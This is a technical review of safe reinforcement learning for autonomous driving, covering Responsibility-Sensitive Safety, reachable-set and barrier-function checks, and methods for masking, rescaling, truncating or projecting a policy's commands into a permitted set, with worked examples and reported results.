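No check can rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop another car from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore propose that the car should never cause a crash and should be able to cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They developed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, at the company Mobileye. They prefer formal rules to a test record because showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every software change.

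For two cars in one lane, the model requires a distance that stays safe whatever the rear car does during its response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that, in the worst case, the rear car accelerates as hard as it can before it starts to brake. With the numbers above and a response time of half a second, the required distance is 23.9 metres. The follower at 20 metres would therefore already have to brake, whereas the check on individual commands still allows gentle acceleration because it uses the actual command instead of assuming the worst one.

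The rules also assign responsibility for avoiding collisions. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, the rear car must keep the distance when two cars travel in the same direction, but both cars are responsible when they approach each other in one lane.

Researchers call this weaker goal legal safety. It excludes unavoidable crashes that others cause. The driving studies below that report no collisions rely on it, partly because the other vehicles in tests on recorded traffic can't react and may drive into the back of a car that wasn't there in the recording. But an agent that brakes hard for no good reason also makes rear-end crashes more likely, and a count of at-fault collisions can miss this.

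### Predicting traffic at an intersection

Isele and colleagues used a probabilistic check for turns at an intersection without signals. Their agent starts from a standstill and either waits or sets off with one of three accelerations. The program predicts that each approaching vehicle will hold its speed, and surrounds it with a margin that grows over time. The margin starts at 2 metres to allow for detection errors and is meant to cover six standard deviations of the prediction error. If the car's path would overlap with any vehicle's margin before the car completes the turn, the program masks that acceleration, with waiting as the fallback.

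With one predicted motion per vehicle, five vehicles and ten time steps require about 50 position checks instead of $7 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, but the guarantee is weaker. By Chebyshev's inequality, a prediction error exceeds $k$ standard deviations with probability at most $1/k^2$. Isele and colleagues halve this bound because only errors in one direction are dangerous, which assumes that errors are symmetrical. At six standard deviations, the bound is 1.4% per vehicle, or 6.9% for five vehicles.

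The results were much better than this bound. Each network trained on 20,000 simulated turns, and the researchers recorded no collisions. The bound is loose because it has to hold for almost any distribution of errors. The simulated drivers also followed a standard model of driving behaviour and never tried to cause a crash.

Even with the check in place, an agent rewarded for keeping its distance learned to delay slightly in light traffic, but in dense traffic it tended to go as soon as a gap opened. The agent performed much better than a fixed rule with a larger safety margin. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) builds on this approach and rejects an alternative with probabilistic guarantees because its computing time rises sharply with the number of road users.

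### Lane changes on the motorway

In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, replaced the probabilistic margins with reachable sets. They used recorded traffic from German motorways, removed one vehicle from each scene and gave the agent that vehicle's starting point and destination. The agent could change lanes to the left or right or continue in its lane. Before each choice, the program does the following:

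1. It computes every position that the surrounding vehicles could occupy, given their physical limits and rules such as the ban on reversing.
2. For each manoeuvre, it generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end.
3. It masks a manoeuvre if none of its trajectories stays clear of the predicted positions.
4. If no manoeuvre remains, it switches to a cruise control designed to keep a safe distance indefinitely.

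The agents trained with the check caused no collisions in training or testing, but they reached their destinations less often than agents without it. When the researchers added the check to agents that had trained without it, those agents reached the destination in 87% of scenarios, about the same as the better of the two agents trained with it. For that agent, the lower success rate therefore seems to come from the check itself rather than from training with it.

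The average training step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, mainly because the program had to generate and check trajectories for every manoeuvre instead of only the chosen one. Total training time increased less, by a factor of 16, because the agents needed only about a third as many steps.

The check was cautious even though some of its assumptions were optimistic. The study's safe-distance formula assumes that both cars can brake at 11.5 m/s² and that the follower reacts within 0.32 seconds. Under these assumptions, two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of only 6.4 metres, compared with 18.3 metres for holding speed in the example above.

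Wang later applied barrier functions to the same kind of motorway traffic. This agent directly controlled acceleration and rate of turn, and the program adjusted each command as little as possible to satisfy limits on distance, lane position, speed and tyre grip. If another driver cut in illegally and no command satisfied every limit, the program first relaxed the required distance to the car behind. It then relaxed the limits that the agent's car had already broken, while returning the car to safety as quickly as possible.

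For simplicity, Wang assumes no reaction time and equal braking ability, so the safety margin requires no gap between two cars at the same speed. This lenient margin may help explain why the check reduced performance so little on the recorded motorway traffic.

### Junctions in towns

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) extends the lane-changing method to junctions in the German city of Aachen. The agent chooses a lane, a direction at the next junction and one of seven accelerations, which gives up to 63 combinations. The program checks each combination in two ways.

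The lane check uses an invariably safe braking set, which contains the positions and speeds from which the car can keep a safe distance from the traffic in its lane. For a lane change, the car also needs a safe distance from the vehicles in the new lane. The intersection check finds the conflict zones where another vehicle's possible routes cross the car's own. It predicts the earliest time the other vehicle could reach each zone, and the car must stay out of that zone from then on.

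Each trajectory ends with one of two fallbacks. The car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates until it has left the intersection and then brakes. Having both lets the car commit to crossing when it has time to clear the intersection.

| Test | Goal reached, no check | Goal reached, with check | Collisions, no check | Collisions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, network with memory | 95.0% | 87.5% | 1.3% | 0% |
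| Lane changes, network without memory | 97.1% | 75.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Barrier functions, recorded motorway | 83.4% | 93.2% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Barrier functions, simulated traffic that reacts | 88.0% | 68.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Urban junction, Bendplatz | 65.9% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Urban junction, Frankenburg | 44.4% | 25.3% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Urban junction, Heckstraße | 75.0% | 28.8% | 1.4% | 0% |

With the check, Wang's agent reached its goal more often on recorded traffic but less often in the simulator, where other vehicles could respond. A version that was also penalized for needing corrections reached its goal 82.4% of the time in the simulator, so much of the drop there came from how the first agent had learned to drive. A policy that relied less on corrections could avoid that part of the drop.

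The losses in towns were much larger, and the researchers tested each check separately to find the cause. With only the lane check, the agent reached its goal more often than the unchecked agent at two of the three junctions (75.8% against 65.9%, and 54.6% against 44.4%). With only the intersection check, it reached its goal less often than the unchecked agent at all three. Neither check alone prevented all collisions.

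The intersection check is so restrictive because it doesn't assume that other drivers will give way. A car 50 metres away at 10 m/s would arrive in 5 seconds at constant speed. If it may accelerate at 8 m/s², the limit in this study, it could arrive in 2.5 seconds, unless the prediction also caps its speed. At a busy junction some vehicle can nearly always get there in time, so the agent waits. Krasowski and colleagues left out a fourth, more complex junction on Neuköllner Straße because the agent mostly stopped there and couldn't reach its goal. They expect that adding traffic rules to the prediction would help. They also left out pedestrians and cyclists, which a check used in real traffic would have to include.

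### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work combines the same basic methods in new ways. *DualShield* (2026) makes Hamilton-Jacobi reachability practical during driving by describing traffic relative to the car. A single table computed in advance then covers many situations, and the program only has to look up whether a state is safe.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check actions suggested by a language model. It goes through the list of suggestions and takes the first one it can verify, while computing fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel. It considers all possible motions of other vehicles when ruling out collisions, but can use their most likely motions when applying traffic rules such as safe distances. This avoids planning every part of the drive around the worst case.

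Learned predictions are an alternative to reachable sets. Huang (2025), in *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, trained a network to predict the collision risk of several possible short-term goals. The agent then chooses the best goal that appears safe. Huang reports faster learning and fewer safety problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But a learned prediction can be wrong, so it doesn't support the induction argument. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists practical limits of reachable sets: dependence on accurate predictions, heavy memory use and long computing times in complex traffic.

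*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) addresses a more basic weakness of barrier functions. Many of them use the current gap as the safety margin and let it shrink by up to a fixed fraction at each step. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h, makes ten decisions a second and may lose 20% of the gap per step. It covers 1.4 metres per step, so this limit has no effect until the gap is below 7 metres. The car needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so by the time the limit requires braking, no available command can satisfy it.

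Xu and colleagues replace the present gap with the smallest gap that would occur if every vehicle applied the command under consideration and then braked to a standstill along its route. If $B(s)$ is this smallest gap, minus a required clearance, the condition is

$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the margin that a vehicle may use up in one step. Braking immediately always satisfies the condition if $B(s_t)$ is not negative, because it follows the very plan that the program used to compute $B(s_t)$. The next state then has a non-negative margin as well, and the induction argument applies. The fallback manoeuvre has become part of the barrier function.

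The vehicles also have to avoid using the same free space. For each pair, the program limits how much the gap between them may shrink and gives the larger share of that amount to the vehicle approaching the other. Each vehicle can then choose a command without knowing the other's choice. The program represents vehicles as rectangles, whereas many earlier methods used circles, which waste space in narrow lanes.

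In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, this check prevented every collision by policies that were unsafe without it. The earlier methods compared either collided, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. Xu and colleagues also tested the policies in recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 vehicles. The median travel time was 14% shorter than for the human drivers, and there were no collisions.

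These simulations used the same intersection on Neuköllner Straße where the earlier urban agent had mostly stood still, but under very different assumptions. The earlier agent had to allow for human drivers who might do anything within their physical limits. Xu and colleagues instead assume that all automated vehicles cooperate and share their positions, speeds and routes without delay. This removes much of the uncertainty that kept the earlier agent waiting, so the improvement can't be credited to the new barrier function alone.

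## Sampling a command inside the permitted set

After a program works out the permitted set, the agent has to draw a command from it. Masking restricts the policy before the draw, so the agent can never draw a forbidden command. If there are only a few possible commands, the program just removes the forbidden ones. For continuous commands such as acceleration and steering, a designer can either rescale the policy's output to fit the permitted set or keep the policy's distribution and cut off the part outside the set.

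### Crossing options off a list

A policy that chooses from a list gives each option $a$ a score $z_a$ and a probability proportional to $e^{z_a}$. The mask sets the scores of forbidden options to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. The remaining probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to one:

$$\pi'(a \mid o) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}} \pi(b \mid o)} & a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

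Suppose a policy gives 50% to moving left, 30% to keeping its lane and 20% to moving right. If another car occupies the left lane, the mask changes these to 0%, 60% and 40%. If the agent then keeps its lane and does better than average, the update raises the score for keeping the lane, lowers the score for moving right and leaves the score for moving left unchanged. An update based on the original probabilities would also lower the score for moving left, which the agent could not choose.

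The lane-changing agents in the previous section used masks of this kind. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design in which fuzzy-logic traffic rules mask the lane changes but the continuous longitudinal commands stay unmasked. A designer could extend the mask to those commands by dividing their range into a list of discrete values, but a fixed list can leave few or no permitted options. With steering angles 5 degrees apart, straight ahead was the only one permitted above 40 km/h.

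### Rescaling an interval

If the permitted set is a single interval from $l$ to $u$, the policy can output a number $x$ between −1 and 1, which the program stretches to fit:

$$a = l + \frac{x+1}{2}\,(u-l)$$

For the car following another at 20 metres, the safety check permits accelerations from −6 to 0.92 m/s², and a policy output of 0.5 maps to −0.81 m/s². If the car accelerates at 0.92 m/s² and the lead car holds its speed, the next interval is −6 to −0.13 m/s², and the same output gives −1.60 m/s². The command is always permitted, but the acceleration a given output produces depends on the limits, so the policy needs them as input.

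If the limit on each command doesn't depend on the values of the others, each command can have its own interval, and the permitted set is a box. Rescaling multiplies the probability density by $2/(u-l)$ for each command. This factor doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the policy gradient is unchanged. The learning algorithm can treat the rescaling as part of the environment.

The output must stay between −1 and 1, which a normal distribution doesn't ensure. *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses a Beta distribution, which covers only the range from 0 to 1, and rescales its draws to the safe interval. When the safe set isn't a box, the method uses the largest box that fits inside it. A simulated quadcopter trained this way learned to fly around an obstacle without leaving the safe set during training. An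 agent that used a normal distribution and a safety filter to correct its commands also stayed safe, but it failed to reach the goal when the obstacle blocked the direct path.

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied interval rescaling to motorway driving. They point out that the linear formula has no fixed point. An output of zero means −2.54 m/s² in the first interval above and −3.07 in the second, so the agent has no constant output for holding its speed. Their alternative stretches each side separately and keeps zero at zero:

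$$a = \begin{cases} u\,x & x \ge 0 \\ -l\,x & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With limits of −6 and 0.92, an output of 0.5 now maps to 0.46 and −0.5 maps to −3. The formula only works if zero is permitted, so it fails for the interval from −6 to −0.13, where the car must brake. It also has a kink at zero. A smooth version, $a = 2lux / \big((l+u)x - (u-l)\big)$, passes through the same three points but also requires zero to be permitted.

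In the motorway test, an agent chose a target speed and a lateral position on a three-lane road, and conventional controllers carried out its choices. The program calculated the limits on these choices from stopping distances, assuming that all vehicles braked equally well and that reaction time was zero. Agents with limits never crashed, even at the start of training, and their performance levelled off after about 200,000 steps. The performance of agents without limits took about 800,000 steps to level off, and these agents crashed occasionally even after extensive training, although the reward penalised collisions.

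The crash-free record depends on the simulated drivers behaving as the limits assumed. The gain in training speed depends on the task. When De Cooman and colleagues used similar limits to help an agent balance a pendulum, the agent earned higher rewards early on, but training took as long as it did without them. They suggest that the agent needed time to learn how the limits changed the effect of its outputs.

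A single interval can also leave out good commands. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, but the positions in between are unsafe. In such cases, the motorway program kept only the safe interval nearest to the car's current position.

Limits on how fast a command can change produce a box that moves at every step. In *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, Liao, Yu and Yang (2026) compute each command $i$ from its previous value and an unbounded output $x_i$:

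$$a_i = a_i^{\text{prev}} + R_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1+x_i^2}}$$

$R_i$ is the largest change allowed in the chosen direction, which is the smaller of the rate limit and the distance left to the end of the range. Suppose the front wheels are at 28 degrees, can turn 3 degrees per step and cannot turn past 30. An output of 1 moves them to 29.4 degrees, and −1 moves them to 25.9.

An earlier method used one radius for all commands, set by the command that can change least. When one of two commands can change four times as far as the other, the resulting circle covers only 20% of the box. On a simulated running task with six commands, SAC reached a reward of 4,290 with separate radii and 1,432 with a single radius. On a task with three commands, which is closer to a car, the gap was much smaller (2,610 against 2,195).

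### The ray mask and the generator mask

A box fits poorly when commands share a limited resource. If braking and cornering share 11.3 m/s² of grip, the permitted accelerations form a disc. The largest square inside it covers 64% of the area and allows at most 8 m/s² of braking, even on a straight road. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) developed two ways to map a policy's output into shapes other than boxes.

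The ray mask draws a line from the centre $c$ of the permitted set through the command $a$ that the policy has drawn. It then shrinks the distance from the centre:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{perm}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{perm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances along that line from the centre to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the full command range. Suppose braking and cornering can each go up to 11.3 m/s² in the full range. A request for the maximum of both becomes 8 m/s² of each, which is at the grip limit. A request for half the maximum of both, or 5.65 m/s² each, becomes 4 m/s² each, even though the tyres could have delivered the original request. In return, different requests always produce different commands, unlike with the racing controller of Wang, Yuan and Sun.

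The permitted set has to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted commands stays inside the set. The program must also be able to find a centre and the distance to the edge. The mapping changes the probability density, but again by a factor that doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the ordinary policy gradient remains correct.

The ray mask works less well for long, thin sets. If a permitted rectangle is ten times as long as it is wide, only about 6% of the directions from its centre lead to the two short ends. Most outputs fall near the middle, so the agent rarely explores the ends. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* corrects this by adjusting the directions before applying a radial mapping, so that equal areas of output map to more nearly equal areas of the permitted set. For sets with many dimensions, it approximates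 both the output region and the permitted set with ellipsoids and uses a linear transformation between them.

The generator mask is for zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding line segments together. Start at the centre and move forwards or backwards along each of $P$ arrows, up to the arrow's full length. The points you can reach form the zonotope. Two arrows at right angles give a rectangle, and three arrows in a plane give a hexagon. The policy outputs how far to move along each arrow, as a list $\beta$ of numbers between −1 and 1, and the command is

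$$a' = c + G\beta,$$

where the columns of the matrix $G$ are the arrows. The arrows can change from state to state, but their number must stay the same because the network has a fixed number of outputs.

With more arrows than commands, different outputs can produce the same command, and the gradient has to account for this. If $\beta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient is

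$$\nabla_\mu \log \pi'(a') = G^\top (G \Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(a' - c - G\mu).$$

Suppose a single acceleration command has two arrows of length 1, and the policy's two outputs each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the policy draws 0.5 and 0, the command is 0.5 above the centre. The ordinary gradient would be 0.5 for the first output and 0 for the second. The formula gives 0.25 for each, because you can't tell from the command alone which output produced it. If $G$ is square and invertible, the two gradients are the same. For a box, both masks reduce to interval rescaling.

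### Four tests of continuous masking

Stolz and colleagues compared these masks with a truncated distribution, which cuts off the policy's distribution outside the permitted set. They trained PPO agents ten times on each of four simulated tasks. In the "seeker" task, a point has to reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle. Two tasks require the agent to keep a quadrotor drone stable, with two or four commands, and the last uses a two-legged robot with a limit on the combined power of its six joints. The replacement agent swapped each forbidden command for a random permitted one.

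| Task | Share of commands permitted | No restriction | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Quadrotor, two commands | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Quadrotor, four commands | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | about 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | Not tested |

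The numbers are average returns after training, and higher is better. All the masks did better than no restriction, but the differences between masks are less certain. In the seeker task, for example, the returns had standard deviations of 16 to 22 points. On the quadrotors, random replacement did about as well as masking, so restricting the actions mattered more there than how the agent sampled from the permitted ones.

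The walking robot's result exaggerates the ray mask's advantage because an episode ended as soon as the unrestricted agent exceeded the power limit, which more than 92% of the possible commands did. When the researchers removed the limit, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its commands were within the former limit. The ray mask kept most of that performance while staying within the limit at every step.

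The shape of the permitted set also mattered. On the quadrotor with two commands, the program often couldn't find a suitable box, because the drone's rotation depends on the difference between its two thrusts and its climb depends on their sum. For the walking robot, the researchers used a zonotope with 36 arrows. In early tests with 12 arrows, which covered less of the permitted set, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. A zonotope with more arrows fits the set more closely but gives the policy more outputs to learn.

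Truncation was the slowest method. Training the walking robot took 0.35 hours without restriction, 0.56 with the generator mask, 0.96 with the ray mask and about 60 with truncation. Truncation is slow because it samples with a random walk whose number of steps grows with the cube of the number of commands.

### Learning the mapping

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) replaced the geometric formula with a trained network. The method needs only a program $g(s,a)$ that returns 1 for a permitted command and 0 for a forbidden one. The permitted set can have any shape, including separate pieces for passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

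The first network, $\pi_f(s,z)$, turns a list of numbers $z$ into a command. It should produce every permitted command equally often when $z$ is uniformly random, so the target density is

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{g(s,a)}{\int g(s,a')\,da'}.$$

Training repeats these steps:

1. The program generates a situation, draws many random values of $z$ and computes the resulting commands.
2. It estimates how densely the commands cover each region by placing a small bell curve at each one.
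3. It adds noise to the commands, to test nearby ones that the network doesn't yet produce, and checks each with $g$.
4. It adjusts the network to bring the estimated density closer to the target.

A second policy then learns, using PPO or SAC, to choose $z$. The update uses the probability of $z$ instead of the probability of the final command, which would be hard to compute. A single bell curve over $z$ can become two clusters of commands, so the agent can explore both ways round an obstacle.

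The first test was a robot arm with seven joints and an exact $g$. PPO with the mapping learned faster and reached a higher reward than ordinary PPO or a Lagrangian version. The second test was closer to driving, with a vehicle that moved at constant speed, couldn't turn too sharply and had to collect targets among 30 obstacles. Its commands were curved path segments described by five numbers, and $g$ checked 64 points along each segment. Ordinary SAC ended every episode with a violation. The agent with the mapping did much better, and improved again after 5 to 10 million steps as it began to plan routes around the obstacles. Theile and colleagues trained only three agents per method.

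The trained network still produces some forbidden commands, especially ones that fall between separate pieces of the permitted set, so it can't enforce a hard restriction on its own. In the robot-arm test, the researchers eliminated violations by adding a check that kept the arm still whenever the network proposed a forbidden movement. A moving car would need a verified fallback manoeuvre instead.

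### Drawing from a truncated distribution

All these mappings change what a policy's output means from one state to the next. Truncation avoids this, because an output of 0.5 m/s² always means 0.5 m/s². The new density is

$$\pi'(a \mid o) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{Z} \quad \text{for } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}, \qquad Z = \int_{\mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}} \pi(\tilde a \mid o)\,d\tilde a,$$

and zero elsewhere. $Z$ is the probability that the original policy would have drawn a permitted command.

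Suppose the policy for the following car is a normal distribution with mean 2 m/s² and standard deviation 1, and the permitted interval is again −6 to 0.92. Then $Z$ is about 0.14. The simplest sampling method is rejection, which draws from the original policy until it gets a permitted command. Only 14% of draws are permitted, so this takes about seven tries on average, and about one decision in 90 takes more than 30. If the policy's mean were 5 instead of 2, the average would be about 44,000 tries, far too many for a car that must decide several times a second.

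For a single interval, the program can avoid rejection altogether. It draws a number $y$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$a = F^{-1}\big(F(l) + y\,(F(u) - F(l))\big),$$

where $F(a)$ is the probability that the original policy draws a command below $a$. In the example, $y = 0.5$ gives 0.52 m/s². The same method works for a box if the policy draws each command independently.

Other convex shapes need a different method. Stolz and colleagues used a random walk called hit-and-run:

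1. Start from a permitted command and choose a random direction.
2. Find where a line in that direction crosses the edges of the permitted set.
3. Draw a new command from the policy's distribution along the line, cut off at those edges.
4. Repeat from the new command, enough times for the starting point to stop mattering.

With six commands they took 216 steps per draw, which explains the 60 hours of training. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff combined the two approaches. Their program tries rejection up to 100 times and switches to the random walk if every draw fails. It would almost never switch in the example with mean 2, but nearly always would with mean 5. In tests on random shapes with up to six dimensions, the combination removed the very long delays of pure rejection and was usually much faster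 than the random walk alone.

If the permitted set consists of separate intervals, the program first chooses one with probability proportional to its share of $Z$ and then samples inside it. This would let the program choose between gaps on either side of an obstacle, which De Cooman's method can't do.

After training, engineers often switch off the randomness and use the most probable command. For a normal distribution limited to an interval, the most probable command is the mean if the mean is permitted, and otherwise the limit nearest to it. The car in the example would therefore always accelerate at 0.92 m/s², the limit set by the safety check.

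### Why the gradient must include the cut-off

Truncation also changes the policy gradient, because $Z$ depends on the policy's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a \mid o) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid o) - \nabla_\theta \log Z$$

Suppose the car in the example draws 0.5 m/s². If the update ignores truncation, the gradient with respect to the mean is $(0.5 - 2)/1^2 = -1.5$. But raising the mean pushes more of the distribution out of the permitted interval, so the gradient of $\log Z$ is about −1.59. Subtracting it gives the correct gradient, $-1.5 + 1.59$, or about +0.09. If 0.5 did better than average, the correct update raises the mean slightly, while the uncorrected one lowers it sharply.

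The sign flips because the truncated policy's draws average 0.41, not 2. A draw of 0.5 is slightly above that average, so raising the mean a little makes it more probable. In general, the correct gradient is the draw minus the average of the truncated distribution, divided by $\sigma^2$.

This error doesn't necessarily ruin training. In a given state, the missing term is the same for every command and the advantages $Q - V$ average to zero, so with exact advantages the errors cancel over many draws. But real advantage estimates are noisy, and the missing term amplifies the noise. In the example, the typical size of the uncorrected gradient is 1.65, compared with 0.44 for the correct one. PPO also makes several updates from the same batch by comparing each command's new and old probabilities, and that comparison is wrong if it ignores a change in $Z$.

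For SAC the problem is more direct, because its bonus for randomness depends on the log-probability. Moving the mean further outside the permitted interval makes every permitted command less probable under the original distribution. An uncorrected agent can therefore receive a larger bonus while its actual commands bunch at the edge of the interval.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff tested how much the correction matters. They could compute $Z$ exactly for boxes. For polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, they approximated $Z$ using the largest box inside the shape, the smallest box around it, or a weighted average of the two. They trained SAC and PPO agents ten times each on seeker tasks in two and three dimensions and on a quadrotor with two commands.

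Agents that used the untruncated values mostly failed to learn. On both seeker tasks, they did poorly with either algorithm. On the quadrotor with a box-shaped permitted set, the uncorrected PPO agent failed after some initial progress, and the uncorrected SAC agent didn't learn at all. With the exact correction, both did well. The exception was PPO with polytopes on the quadrotor, where the uncorrected agent did slightly better than the agents with approximate corrections.

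The outer box often led to the highest returns, even though it had larger errors than the other two approximations in separate numerical tests. The researchers suggest that estimates of $Z$ become unstable when the permitted set is very small, and that a slight overestimate avoids this.

The earlier study by Stolz and colleagues also ignored the change in $Z$, but its truncated agents learned all three tasks they were tested on. One possible reason is that the earlier study tuned the learning settings separately for each method and task, while the later one tuned them for the standard algorithms and reused them for the truncated versions. The later study's seeker tasks also had several obstacles instead of one. The correction is mathematically well founded, but an uncorrected agent may do better with careful tuning than it did in the later study.

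None of these benchmarks involves a road vehicle. The box is probably the case most relevant to driving, since the comfort limits of Rothenhäusler and colleagues already produce a rectangle of accelerations and steering rates. The exact correction for a rectangle adds very little computation.

### Training the policy to propose permitted commands

Rejection sampling is fast if the policy rarely proposes forbidden commands. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) trains the policy to propose fewer of them by also learning from rejected draws. When the policy proposes a forbidden command, the program records an imaginary step in which the state stays the same and the agent receives a penalty $-K$, then draws again. Only permitted commands reach the vehicle, so the agent can learn from the penalty without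 committing the violation.

The rejected draws become part of the learning problem, so SAC can use the original policy's probabilities without computing $Z$. Hung and colleagues prove that the added penalty doesn't change which permitted policy is best, but their proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Driving rewards often include large negative values for crashes. Without rescaling, an agent that expects a crash might learn to keep proposing forbidden commands because the imaginary steps postpone the crash.

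The weight is hard to choose, as with other penalties, so the researchers trained one network on many weights at once and gave it the weight as an input. In two tests with simulated robots, this worked better than training with any of three fixed weights.

Across eight tasks, 72% to nearly 100% of proposals were permitted. Even at 72%, rejection needs about 1.4 tries on average. On four robot tasks, choosing a command took 45 to 64 microseconds, compared with 67 to 303 for the other methods. The tasks involved simulated robots, network traffic and bicycle sharing, but no road vehicles. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff object that rejection still has no guaranteed time limit. In their tests after training, Hung and colleagues moved any remaining forbidden commands to the nearest permitted one.

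### When training is certain to converge

Suttle and colleagues proved that a policy gradient method can converge while sampling only from a truncated distribution. Their algorithm includes the gradient of $Z$, which it estimates from random points in the permitted set. If the update steps shrink at a suitable rate, the policy's weights approach a point where the gradient of the expected return is zero. This may be only a local optimum, so better driving may still be possible. Reducing the gradient to a size of about $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many samples.

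The proof assumes that the permitted set is known exactly and never shrinks below some minimum size. The two-car example breaks the second assumption, because the permitted set can shrink to full braking alone. $Z$ is then zero, so the truncated distribution doesn't exist. The program has to switch to the fallback manoeuvre, which the proof doesn't cover.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any region of safe states within a limited number of steps. This is plausible for a car lapping a circuit, but less so for a one-way journey. The theorem applies to a specific algorithm that collects experience in episodes of random length. Suttle and colleagues used PPO in their experiments, and the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

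## Correcting a command after the policy has chosen it

Masking requires a description of the permitted commands before the policy chooses one. Alternatively, the policy can draw from its full range, and the program can correct the command afterwards if it is forbidden. This can take much less computation, because the program only has to check one command and have one safe substitute ready.

### Replacement and projection

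Take the car that follows another at 20 metres. The safety check permits accelerations from −6 to 0.92 m/s², and the policy proposes 2.

| Method | Executed acceleration |
|---|---|
| Projection | 0.92 m/s² |
| Replacement with a random permitted command | Anything from −6 to 0.92 m/s², on average −2.54 |
| Replacement with the fallback manoeuvre | −6 m/s² |
| Interval rescaling, for comparison | 0.15 m/s² |

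Rescaling changes 2 to 0.15 because 2 lies eight-ninths of the way up the full range of −6 to 3, and 0.15 lies the same fraction of the way up the permitted range. It also changes commands that were already permitted, so a proposal of 0 becomes −1.39, whereas replacement and projection leave permitted commands unchanged.

Projection looks for the permitted command closest to the proposal $a$:

$$a' = \arg\min_{\hat a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{perm}}} \|\hat a - a\|^2$$

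If the safe values of a single command form one interval, the correction clips the command to that interval. With several commands, the program has to solve a small optimisation problem at every time step, and the corrected commands depend on how the designer weighs a change in steering against a change in acceleration.

### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced this problem to a few multiplications. Their "safety layer" tracks signals that must stay below a limit $C$, such as closeness to a wall. Before reinforcement learning starts, a small network learns from random driving how each signal responds to a command over one time step:

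$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

If at most one limit is binding at a time, the projection has an exact formula:

$$a' = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the network predicts that steering raises the signal twice as much as throttle does, so $g = (1, 2)$, and the signal can rise by only 1 before it reaches the limit. A proposal of 0.8 throttle and 0.6 steering would raise the signal by 2. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.2$, so the correction lowers throttle by 0.2, to 0.6. It lowers steering by twice as much, to 0.2, because steering has twice the effect on the signal.

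Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. In ten runs per task, the agents with the layer never broke a limit. Agents that received a penalty near the walls kept breaking limits with each of the six penalty zones the researchers tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

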